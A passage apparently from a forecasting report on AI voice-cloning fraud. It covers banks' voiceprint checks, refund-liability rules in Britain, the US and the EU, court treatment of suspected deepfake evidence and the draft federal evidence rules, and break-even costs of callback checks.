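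| Restricting them | Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that banks were combining voice with a PIN or security question. |
| Dropping them | Amazon closed its service, but as a supplier and not a bank. |

These examples can't show how common each response is. Banks advertise new services but have little reason to advertise removing them, so public announcements will make voiceprints look more popular than they are. Checking the same ten banks' pages each year, as the call centre question requires, avoids some of this bias.

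American Banker surveyed 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. Among national banks, 47% had changed their processes. Those changes could range from dropping voiceprints to adding a training video, so the survey is a better measure of concern about deepfakes than of how many institutions have stopped using vulnerable checks.

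More than a year later, many banks still regarded voice cloning as an emerging threat, according to *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026). Goldstein runs a company that sells fraud detection, and Sattar advises it, so they have no obvious reason to understate banks' concern. They also report that roughly one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. That figure is weak evidence of the fraud rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine calls would flag one in 1,000 even if there were no fraud.

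The savings help explain why banks keep voiceprints. In the earlier example, a large bank would spend up to $4.5 million more a year if it went back to security questions. If one bank lost a fifth of the £7.9 million that British criminals stole through telephone banking in 2025, and voiceprint failures caused the entire loss, it would lose about £1.6 million, or roughly $2 million. Losses would have to more than double before the bank saved money by dropping voiceprints, although one widely reported theft could lead it to drop them much sooner.

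Voiceprints should be easier to remove than texted codes because not every customer has enrolled, so a bank already has another way to identify callers. A bank can also stop accepting the voice as proof of identity while still comparing it with recordings of known fraudsters. In a forecast, that would count as withdrawal, because a matching voice would no longer get anyone into an account.

### How liability changes a bank's decision

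A criminal with a cloned voice can deceive either the bank or its customer. In the first case the criminal calls the bank, passes as the customer and moves the money. In the second, the criminal persuades the customer to send it. The same software may produce both voices, but the law often treats the losses differently:

| Consumers in | Criminal deceives the bank | Criminal deceives the customer |
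|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The bank normally refunds the customer | The sending and receiving banks usually refund the customer, up to £85,000 |
| United States | The bank bears most of the loss if the customer reports it promptly | The customer usually bears the loss |
| European Union | The bank normally refunds all but a small amount | The customer usually bears the loss; new rules will make banks refund some of these payments |

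#### The United Kingdom

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct an excess of up to £100, and can refuse a customer who was grossly careless, unless the customer is vulnerable.

UK Finance reports that victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the rules in the first year. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives the same percentage for the first 18 months, or £316 million. In the regulator's calculation, the other 12% includes the excess and any loss above the cap, so firms did not necessarily withhold it wrongly.

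The rules exclude many payments. Of about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, 301,500 were eligible for reimbursement. The scheme covers individuals, small businesses, and charities with an annual income below £1 million. It applies only to payments made within the UK through certain payment systems. The accounts clerk's employer would probably be too large to qualify. A company that pays a fraudster posing as its chief executive usually has to bear the loss or try to recover it in court.

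For the payments it covers, the scheme raises *L* in the bank's break-even formula from nearly nothing to half the reimbursed loss. The cap then limits how much the bank will spend on checks, and it weakens the bank's incentive most on the largest payments, where customers can lose the most. Suppose a callback costs £5, stops 90% of frauds and causes no false alarms. The sending bank can lose at most about £42,500 on one claim, so the callback pays for itself once more than one payment in 7,650 is fraudulent, whether the payment is £85,000 or £1 million. If the bank bore the full loss on a £1 million payment, the callback would pay for itself once fraud exceeded one payment in 180,000.

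Most claims are far smaller. The regulator's figures imply an average loss of about £1,200, of which the sending bank would bear roughly £600. At that level, a £5 callback would be worthwhile only if more than one payment in 108 were fraudulent. An automatic warning that cost 1p and stopped 10% of frauds would pay for itself if one payment in 6,000 were fraudulent. Reimbursement should therefore lead banks to use many more automatic warnings than phone calls, with staff calling only about payments that software has flagged.

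Banks can also delay a payment at little cost to themselves. Since October 2024, British law has let them hold a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Reimbursement gives them a reason to use that power. But a delay could make a genuine customer lose the house they are buying, so a bank's own costs are a poor guide to whether it is delaying too many payments.

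Fraudsters need accounts to receive stolen money, and often use "money mules", people who let criminals use their accounts. A bank that has to pay half the bill whenever one of its accounts receives a fraudulent payment has more reason to check new customers' identities carefully and to close mule accounts quickly.

Banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator says it has seen no indication that people are significantly less cautious, and reports that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But that percentage partly depends on how strictly firms apply a lenient standard, and customers could take more risks without many becoming careless enough to lose a claim. The number of claims rose for the first 13 months and has since been roughly steady, which is also somewhat reassuring, though better bank controls could be hiding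 a fall in caution. A stronger test would compare how customers respond to the same payment warning when they are and aren't eligible for a refund.

#### The United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a US consumer's loss from transfers someone else makes without permission, and the bank bears the rest. The limit is generally $50 if the consumer reports a lost card or stolen password within two business days of learning about it, and $500 after that. It can rise further if the consumer ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days.

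The Act generally doesn't protect a customer who is tricked into sending the money. Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, has required refunds for some impostor scams since 2023, but most deceived customers have no right to a refund. Wire transfers and business accounts mostly fall under separate commercial law.

American banks therefore have a much stronger financial reason to stop a clone from fooling their own call centres than to stop one from fooling a customer. If banks consider only the money, they will probably drop voiceprints before they start routinely questioning customers about their payments. A bank may still step in to protect its reputation or keep a customer, but those benefits are harder to put into the formula than a refund.

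Delays can also create legal risk. Benda, speaking for the American Bankers Association, asked Congress to protect banks from lawsuits when they delay or restrain suspicious funds in good faith. Without that protection, a bank's cheapest choice is to release suspicious payments, because it could face a complaint for holding a genuine one and usually pays nothing for releasing a fraudulent one.

#### The European Union

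EU law already makes banks refund most unauthorised payments and require two separate kinds of proof of identity for many electronic payments. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. It would require a bank to refund a customer deceived by someone posing as that bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks would also have to hold suspicious payments and check that the payee's name matches the account.

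This is narrower than the British scheme. Banks would have to refund a customer deceived by a clone of a bank employee, but generally not one deceived by a clone of a daughter or chief executive. European banks would therefore have a strong reason to help customers confirm that a call comes from the bank, for example by showing a message in the app during the call, but less reason to question a payment to a supposed relative.

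The agreement would also make an online platform compensate the bank if the platform knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. These duties will apply only after formal adoption and a transition period, probably in 2028. A forecaster should therefore date any effect on banks from the end of that period, though some banks will start earlier because they need time to build the systems.

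The new rules may make voiceprints less useful to banks. The current rules require proofs from two of three categories: something the customer knows, has or is. A voice counts as something the customer is. A draft quoted by longform.social would allow two proofs from the same category if they are independent. A bank could then drop the voice check and rely on two separate things the customer has, without asking for a password.

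### What supervisors and the industry asked for in 2026

*Mitigating AI-Powered Attacks Against Identity and Authentication* (February 2026) is the most relevant US guidance, and it came from a public-private group that the Treasury Department sponsored. It describes ten kinds of attack. Benda lists its three broad categories as deepfake impersonation, creating false identities, and AI agents that automate fraud and account takeovers. ABA Banking Journal announced the paper's release on 26 March in *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026).

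The report includes a "maturity model", a set of steps for institutions with different levels of resources. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partnership to help financial services firms address gen AI-related cyber risks*, by two members of the Better Identity Coalition, explains that smaller institutions often lack the money or expertise to respond, or don't know where to start. More than 130 experts contributed to the report and a companion paper for policymakers over about 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, so it sets no deadline for banks to stop using voiceprints or texted codes.

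One of the companion paper's 20 recommendations is that regulators encourage banks to adopt passkeys and security keys for customers and for their own systems. Others would expand a Social Security service that checks names and numbers, and help states issue digital driving licences. Like passkeys, these licences rely on secret keys that a deepfake can't imitate, as Grant notes in Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services*.

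Rules can slow banks' adoption of new checks even when they don't forbid them. Banks have to satisfy regulators about how they identify new customers and authenticate existing ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that banks won't feel comfortable using passkeys or digital licences until regulators update or clarify those rules. The Treasury has said it will issue guidance on digital credentials for new customers. That should help banks verify who those customers are, but banks would still need a way to use the credentials when an existing customer phones.

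According to Help Net Security, policymakers could achieve the recommendations within two to three years, or by early 2029 if they started at once. Several need new laws or money, so some will probably take longer. The paper also quotes a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that AI-enabled fraud in the United States could reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure is almost 14 times the AI-flagged losses that the FBI recorded in 2025, which is a reason not to treat the projection as a measured trend that will force regulators to act.

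The European Central Bank's October deadline has even less to do with identity checks. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), who chairs the central bank's supervisory board, told the chief executives of the large banks it supervises to submit action plans by 31 October 2026. Buch was concerned that AI can find and exploit software flaws much faster than before, and asked for quicker repairs, better monitoring and closer control of suppliers. The letter mentions multi-factor authentication once, in a list of basic controls, and doesn't mention voice cloning or checks on callers.

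The letter could even delay changes in call centres, because the same technical staff may be responsible for repairing software and installing a new caller check. But it also asks banks to replace outdated systems, which could remove some obstacles to passkeys. The central bank intends to compare the action plans and share its conclusions with banks, and those conclusions would be better evidence than the deadline.

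Change can come much faster under a binding rule, as in Mexico. The FIDO Alliance reports that on 1 July 2026 the country's banking regulator added face recognition to fingerprint checks for in-person transactions and gave banks 90 days to introduce liveness checks. Banks already had to check fingerprints, so they were extending an existing system. Making every bank replace its telephone checks would take longer, and the 90-day deadline isn't evidence that banks met it. Still, the example suggests that much of the delay elsewhere occurs because banks aren't required to change, not because the technology takes long to install.

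### Whether telecoms and platforms should share the cost

British banks argue that they pay for frauds that begin on other companies' services. UK Finance says that 66% of authorised push payment fraud begins online and another 17% through telecoms, but only banks and other payment firms have to reimburse victims. It wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute money and face enforceable duties to prevent fraud.

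Benda makes a similar case about the United States. In the survey of 14 large banks, social media companies took nearly two weeks on average to remove content that impersonated a bank, and left more than 20% of requests unanswered. He also describes a phone company that, within two months of opening, went from no calls to more than 136 million in a single month. An analysis supported by the American Bankers Association indicated that most of the calls were illegal. Callbacks by banks could not have stopped those calls from reaching customers.

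His association proposes that some phone companies post a bond of up to $100,000, so that a fraudulent company can't escape a fine by closing. Phone companies would also have to confirm that a caller has the right to use a number before giving the call the highest level of approval. For advertising, the association supports a bill that would require platforms to verify advertisers and investigate reported fraud within 72 hours.

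Consumer advocates reply that victims need one company that must refund them, because they usually can't tell whether a platform or a phone company was at fault. Advocates say banks are best placed to do it, since the sending bank can stop the payment and the receiving bank chose to open the fraudster's account. In the United States, groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have supported a 2024 bill that would extend refund rights to payments people are tricked into making and split the cost between the two banks.

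Britain's results support the advocates' point about speed. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms closed 82% of claims within five business days, which would be difficult if victims first had to prove which website or phone network caused the loss. UK Finance, however, says reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud", and losses from authorised push payment fraud rose by 19% in 2025. But losses might have risen more without reimbursement, and many investment and romance frauds reported that year began before the reimbursement scheme started.

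The two positions are compatible if the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers money from a company that failed in its duties. The EU's agreement takes this approach with platforms. A bank that can recover more of the refund has less reason to check. In the British example, the sending bank's largest possible loss is £42,500. If phone companies automatically paid a third of every refund and the two banks split the rest, that loss would fall to about £28,300. The £5 callback would then pay for itself only if more than one payment in 5,100 were fraudulent, up from one in 7,650.

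Making phone companies and platforms pay only when they are at fault would avoid much of this problem. When approving a payment, the bank couldn't count on recovering the money from them, so it would still have a reason to check. Fining them instead would preserve the bank's incentive completely, because the fines would go to the government and the bank's share of the refund would stay the same.

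## How courts treat recordings, remote witnesses and disputed losses

Refund rules cover many consumer payments, but a company that pays someone impersonating its chief executive may have to go to court. A judge may have to decide whether a recording of the call is genuine, whether a witness on video is who they claim to be, or who should bear the loss. Judges apply different rules to each question, so a change in one set of rules need not affect the others.

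### How a familiar voice proves a recording

Before a US federal jury can hear a recording, the party offering it has to show that it is what the party says it is. Lawyers call this "authentication", though it is a different task from checking a returning customer. The standard is low because, under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. If so, the jury decides whether it is.

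Someone who has heard the speaker before, even only by phone, can meet this standard by identifying the voice. Judges have long been warier of the name a caller gives on an incoming call, which isn't enough by itself. A call placed to a number assigned to the person in question counts for more, so evidence law already favours something like a callback.

In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a dispute over a settlement agreement in a Virginia federal court, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording after someone who knew the defendant's voice identified it. The case appears in the *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, objects that deepfakes can fool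 the very people who know a voice.

Barrington and colleagues report match rates of 100% for the real speaker, 83.3% for a clone and 11.1% for another person. Suppose the other evidence gives a recording a 40% chance of being genuine. If the alternative is that somebody else was speaking, a witness who recognises the voice raises that chance to about 86% at these rates. If the alternative is a clone, the same testimony raises it only to about 44%. The listeners in the study did not know the speakers, and a close relative's recognition may be worth more.

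Judges and juries also have to decide for themselves whether the recording is genuine. The law professors Henry Zhuhao Wang and Justin Sevier and their co-author Gino Cerrone argue that the rules depend on the unstated premise that people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces their summary.

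### What courts have decided

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, appears to be one of the first cases in which a court caught a party offering a deepfake as real testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two video exhibits with a third that showed the real witness. The people in the suspect videos spoke in a monotone and paused in the wrong places, and their mouth movements didn't match their words.

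The metadata, the technical details stored with a file, also counted against the plaintiffs. In a passage quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Judge Kolakowski pointed out that the metadata for one exhibit listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the camera, but Apple's AI features required an iPhone 15 Pro. Kolakowski dismissed the whole case as a sanction and refused to reconsider in early November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

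The dismissal may deter others from trying the same thing, but it is poor evidence that judges can spot good fakes. Capra calls the video "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

The highest courts of two states have since disagreed about how to show that a video is genuine. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), New York's Court of Appeals ruled 4–3 that a family court should not have accepted videos that seemed to show child abuse. Furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the majority gave this no weight because a faker can start with real footage. It also noted that someone who had held the videos was technically skilled.

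*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court accepted matching details as evidence that a video was authentic. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video. The defendant's lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video, and the court upheld the conviction.

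A forecaster doesn't need to decide which court was right. Matching furniture is weak evidence that a video is authentic if the suspected faker had footage of the room, but much stronger if a faker would have had to obtain pictures of the room, the victim and the tattoo. However, lower courts in New York may now require an expert where those in Iowa wouldn't, which would make the same video much more expensive to use.

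Some fakes never lead to a ruling. In Texas, an informant gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

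### How often litigants claim a deepfake

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges in January 2026, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake in 2024 and 2025. Ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four each.

That makes 24 to 28 challenges. If the judges who didn't reply had similar experiences, federal courts as a whole saw about 30 a year. This figure is small, but it could be too high or too low. One case that a judge cited involved an enlarged clip of a genuine video, and the count leaves out fakes that nobody questioned. The survey didn't cover state courts, which handle nearly all family disputes.

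### The liar's dividend

The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a person gets from falsely calling a genuine recording fake. Someone caught on tape can now claim that software produced the recording, instead of having to explain what they said. This excuse sounds more plausible as people hear more about cloning, and listeners' growing distrust of genuine speech would make it more effective.

An unsupported claim that a recording is a deepfake is almost worthless as evidence, because a liar can make it as easily as the victim of a real fake. A judge who orders an investigation every time someone makes this claim will therefore spend a lot of money checking genuine recordings. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a plaintiff claimed that a casino and the Las Vegas police had inserted false speech into their footage, and pointed to a jolt in the video. The judge rejected the claim, which was based on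 the plaintiff's personal belief, after watching the footage and receiving a sworn statement from the police and an expert report from the casino's owner.

Judges could reduce spending on expert reports by first requiring some evidence that a recording is fabricated. Suppose, hypothetically, that parties challenge 1,000 recordings, of which ten are fake, and that an expert report costs $5,000 and is always right. Reports on all of them would cost $5 million, or $500,000 for each fake found. If the requirement screens out 900 of the genuine recordings and two of the fakes, the remaining 98 reports would cost $490,000, or about $61,000 for each of the eight fakes found, but the other two fakes would go to the jury.

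When a judge admits a recording despite an unsupported claim that it is fake, a lawyer can still repeat that claim to the jury. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a judge refused a defendant's request to inspect wiretap equipment but left him free to tell the jury that the recordings were false. Judges can prevent such attacks, however. In 2019 an appeals court approved a trial judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis.

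### Where the two federal proposals stand

At the end of 2026, the federal courts have two draft rules on AI evidence and have adopted neither. They deal with different problems.

Draft Rule 901(c) covers suspected deepfakes. A party that calls an item fabricated would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, and would normally have to give notice before trial. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine. Someone's recognition of the voice would not ordinarily be enough to meet that standard, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

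Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers, without an expert witness, output that everyone agrees came from AI. It would probably cover a score from voice-comparison or deepfake-detection software. The party would have to show that the software was reliable, usually through an expert, so the rule would often make a cheap automated check expensive to use in court.

The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it narrowed the text from "machine-generated" evidence to AI but decided not to publish the new version yet. It also decided that deepfakes did not yet warrant an amendment because courts had seen so few, but it kept working on Rule 901(c) so that a text would be ready if needed.

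The committee discussed deepfakes again in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the meeting she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both know the subject well, but they have worked on systems for labelling AI content, the main alternative to detection, and so have a professional interest in that approach. After the meeting, 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

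### Whether deepfakes need their own rule

Judges are divided over whether to amend the rules. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, 55% of those who had never seen a deepfake challenge wanted an amendment, compared with five of the 15 who had. A sample of 15 is too small to show that experience makes judges less worried. If 55% of all experienced judges favoured an amendment, a sample of that size would still contain five supporters or fewer about 8% of the time.

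Ed Cheng, a law professor, argues against a special rule. He expects that if anyone can make a convincing fake, jurors will trust recordings less and rely instead on the witness who presents them. Jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and courts generally handle that through cross-examination and experts rather than a separate rule. Capra replies that fakes would fool many jurors before they learned to be suspicious, and that jurors would then distrust genuine recordings as much as fake ones. His second point is hard to answer, because a liar can exploit that distrust to dismiss a genuine recording.

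The case for 901(c) depends mostly on its higher standard of proof. Iowa's courts needed no new rule to reject a bare accusation of fabrication, and 82% of the judges who had never faced a challenge said they would require some initial evidence. But even when a party has good evidence of fabrication, a federal judge today must admit the recording if a reasonable jury could believe it. Capra thinks judges would detect fakes better than jurors because judges would see many such disputes and jurors only one.

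The draft could still fail people when a convincing fake is used against them. Capra has listed eight kinds of evidence that could justify an inquiry, such as inconsistent timestamps or a missing original file. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern what a person could see or hear in the recording. The others require the file's history or outside facts, and the person who made the fake often controls the original file. Someone who can't afford a forensic expert, or can't get access to the device, might never be able to justify an inquiry.

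The Justice Department objected that the published version of Rule 707 could require costly proof about ordinary instruments such as heart monitors, and that few litigants can afford an expert as a precaution. The revised wording covers only AI, which answers part of this objection. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) predicts that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, say parties already introduce AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases.

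### State rules and other countries

Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. A lawyer might meet that duty by asking the client for the original file, which is much cheaper than an expert report on every exhibit. The law has no rule for what a judge should require once the other side shows reason to suspect a fake, so Louisiana would not count towards the five jurisdictions in the forecast question on courts.

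New York is harder to classify because it has no general evidence code, and judges make most of its evidence rules through decisions such as *Matter of M.S.* The question's criteria refer to published rules, so a strict reading would exclude New York however its courts treated familiar voices. The forecaster should decide now whether a binding decision of a state's highest court counts when the state has no code.

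Canadian judges have guidance on deepfake evidence but no new rule. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the council's document is not binding and applies existing principles, such as reliability and chain of custody (the record of who has held an item). Judges should not accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, or dismiss it without looking at the other evidence. An Ontario court took this approach in *R. v. Medow* (2025), accepting that deepfakes were improving but rejecting unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

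English civil courts make it easier to raise a challenge. They normally treat a party as accepting that documents disclosed by the other side, including recordings, are genuine unless it gives notice by a deadline that it wants them proved at trial. The party doesn't need evidence of fabrication to give notice. More challenges may therefore require someone to pay for proof, though English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs, which discourages frivolous challenges.

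### Remote witnesses and online notaries

Remote testimony creates a different problem from recordings, because the court would have to detect a fake while it was happening. In US federal civil trials, a judge can allow remote testimony only for good cause in compelling circumstances, with appropriate safeguards. The official note on the rule calls for safeguards that ensure the witness is accurately identified, but leaves the method to the judge.

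Courts commonly ask a remote witness to hold an identity document up to the camera. This adds little protection against a live face swap, because the witness controls both the face and the document that the court sees. Having an official in the room with the witness is much safer. If the people at a hearing cost $1,200 an hour in total, a two-minute document check costs $40, while sending an official to the witness might cost $300. Most witnesses are already known to one side or the other, so the extra $260 makes most sense for a witness neither side knows whose testimony could decide the case.

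In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself, played a recorded argument to a New York appeals court with its permission. The video showed a younger man, and when a judge asked who he was, Dewald said he had generated him with software. The judges stopped the video within seconds. Dewald wasn't impersonating a real person and admitted what he had done, so the episode doesn't show whether the court would have caught a determined impostor.

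A notary confirms who is signing a document such as a deed. Most US states now let notaries do this by video, and Florida's law is fairly typical. Software examines the signer's identity document, the notary compares it with the person on screen, and the signer usually answers questions drawn from public and commercial records. The notary may charge up to $25, compared with $10 in person. The difference is small compared with the cost of travelling to a notary, so online notarisation can be cheaper overall despite the extra checks.

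The questions are the weakest part. A signer must answer at least four out of five correctly, each with at least five choices, and may try twice. Someone guessing at random would pass an attempt less than 1% of the time. But an impostor who knew three answers from leaked data and guessed the other two would pass 36% of the time, or 59% with two attempts.

In 2024 a Florida title company became suspicious of a seller who claimed to own a vacant lot and asked for a video call. The woman who appeared was AI-generated. The company had noticed other warning signs before the call, but a less suspicious employee might have accepted the video as confirmation of the seller's identity.

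### Who bears a company's loss

If a criminal clones a company director's voice and phones the company's bank to order a payment, the company hasn't authorised it. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted for business wire transfers, the bank normally has to return the money unless it had agreed a security procedure with the company. If it had, the company bears the loss as long as the procedure was "commercially reasonable" and the bank followed it in good faith. But the company can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the criminal didn't gain access through the company's staff or systems.

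The judge, not a jury, decides what is commercially reasonable. The factors include the company's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use. Under amendments to the code that many states have adopted, checking for a known phone number is not by itself a security procedure. Callbacks and biometrics can be part of one, so a court could still find a voiceprint acceptable.

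Two appeals court decisions about stolen online banking details show how this works:

| Case | What the bank did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) | Its software flagged unusual payments as high-risk, but nobody reviewed them or told the customer | The procedure was not commercially reasonable |
| *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014) | It offered a system that required two employees to approve each payment, and the customer declined it twice | The customer bore the loss |

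A bank that paid even though its detector had flagged a cloned voice would be in much the same position as the bank in *Patco*. A bank's cheapest protection is to offer every business customer a callback and keep a signed record of any refusal.

The accounts clerk's case is different because the clerk has authority to make the payment and the bank correctly identifies the company. Article 4A generally treats the payment as authorised no matter how the fraudster obtained it, so the company bears the loss.

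The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023). Fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She gave the instructions herself at a branch, and argued that the bank should have realised she was a victim of fraud. The court held that a bank must carry out a customer's clear and valid instruction, and has no general duty to question whether it is wise. The bank must stop and ask when an agent, such as a company director, gives the instruction and there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the agent is defrauding the customer. This exception would rarely help the clerk's employer, since the clerk is honest. The court allowed Philipp to continue a narrower claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

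Courts can also divide a loss between two companies. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a seller's email account to redirect about $736,000 that a buyer owed for 20 vehicles. The appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which side was better able to prevent the fraud. A buyer that had phoned the seller on a known number would have had a strong case.

### How a ruling could make a callback expected

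The tests in these decisions would also apply to cloned voices, although none of the decisions concern them. Because judges look at what similar businesses generally do, a voluntary check can become an expected one as more businesses adopt it. Nearly all the organisations in the treasury survey already call payees back, so the few that don't will find it harder to argue that they took reasonable care.

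One ruling can change whether other banks find callbacks worthwhile. A bank that expects a court to uphold its voice check has little financial reason to add a callback, even for large payments. But if an appeals court held that a voice alone was not commercially reasonable, the bank would bear the full loss from an unauthorised payment, and a callback would pay for itself on large transfers. Banks' lawyers would probably rewrite their contracts long before a second case was decided.

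### Court events that should change a forecast

Federal rules take years to come into force even without delays. Capra calculated that if the committee had voted in spring 2026 to publish 901(c), the rule could have taken effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. The committee didn't take that vote, and a year's delay moves the earliest date to December 2029. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the dates for Rule 707.

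| Step | Rule 707 | Rule 901(c), if the committee acts in spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee votes to publish | 2 May 2025 | May 2027 |
| Standing Committee, which oversees it, agrees | 10 June 2025 | June 2027 |
| Public comment | August 2025 to February 2026 | August 2027 to February 2028 |
| Advisory committee reviews comments | 7 May 2026: held for more study | May 2028 |
| Senior judges and the Supreme Court approve | – | September 2028 to April 2029 |
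| Rule takes effect | – | 1 December 2029 |

A federal rule could arrive a month before the forecast closes, but only if the committee votes by spring 2027 and nothing goes wrong afterwards. Without that vote, the federal courts will almost certainly not be one of the five jurisdictions. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Even if the federal rule arrived on time, at least four states would also have to act. States often copy federal evidence rules, but usually after those rules take effect, so a state that adopts the 901(c) text early would be a more useful signal than another committee discussion.

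Repeating the judges' survey would also help. If the share of judges who had seen a deepfake challenge rose from under 2% to 10%, the committee could no longer cite a lack of cases as its reason for waiting. An appeals court could have the same effect sooner if it overturned a conviction because of a cloned recording.

For business payments, an appeals court ruling on whether a bank may rely on a caller's voice should affect the forecast for bank call centres more than any change in the evidence rules, because it would decide who pays and could take effect immediately. A trial judge's ruling should count for less because other courts needn't follow it, and so should a settlement, because the bank's security procedure may never become public.

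## Combining the evidence into a dated forecast

A court ruling can change who pays for a failed check, but a bank's response still depends on how common fraud is and what a better check costs. To put a date on the end of default trust, a forecaster has to combine these estimates, one setting at a time:

1. Pick one setting and one kind of request, such as phone requests to pay $100,000 or more.
2. Estimate today's fraud rate and the cost of one check.
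3. Choose a low, a middle and a high path for each.
4. Estimate how long institutions take to act once a check is worth making.
5. Calculate the break-even value for each year on each path.
6. Weight the paths and turn the results into probabilities.
7. Set dates for reviewing the forecast, and decide in advance what would change it.

### Three paths for a $6 callback

The callback in the earlier examples costs $6, stops 90% of frauds and causes no false alarms. If one request in 100,000 is fraudulent, it breaks even when the average loss per fraud is about $667,000. Suppose its cost falls 20% a year from the end of 2026. On the low path the fraud rate stays flat, and on the high path it doubles every year.

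The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts predicted the losses from online crime that people report to the FBI. The median expert expected losses to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $70 billion if it is rapid. That is growth of about 14% or 22% a year. The middle path uses 22% because the slow scenario treats AI as merely a capable assistant, which already understates current systems. This is only a rough guide, because the survey covers total losses rather than the fraud rate, and many of the crimes involve no impersonation.

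| End of year | Flat fraud rate | Growing 22% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $667,000 | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| 2027 | $533,000 | $437,000 | $267,000 |
| 2028 | $427,000 | $287,000 | $107,000 |
| 2029 | $341,000 | $188,000 | $43,000 |

On the high path, three doublings of the fraud rate divide the break-even value by eight, while cheaper checks divide it by only about two. The assumed 20% annual fall in the cost of a check may be optimistic, because the current $6 pays for ten minutes of a clerk's time and the reduced amount would cover only about five minutes by the end of 2029. If callbacks still took ten minutes, the break-even value on the high path would end at $83,000.

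### Cheaper checks and a bigger bill

Suppose a group of companies makes 1,000 payments a year above $667,000, and halving the threshold always doubles the number of payments above it. The companies check every payment above the break-even value.

| End of year | Cost of one check | Yearly checks and spending, fraud doubling | Yearly checks and spending, fraud flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $6.00 | 1,000 for $6,000 | 1,000 for $6,000 |
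| 2027 | $4.80 | 2,500 for $12,000 | 1,250 for $6,000 |
| 2028 | $3.84 | 6,250 for $24,000 | 1,563 for $6,000 |
| 2029 | $3.07 | 15,625 for $48,000 | 1,953 for $6,000 |

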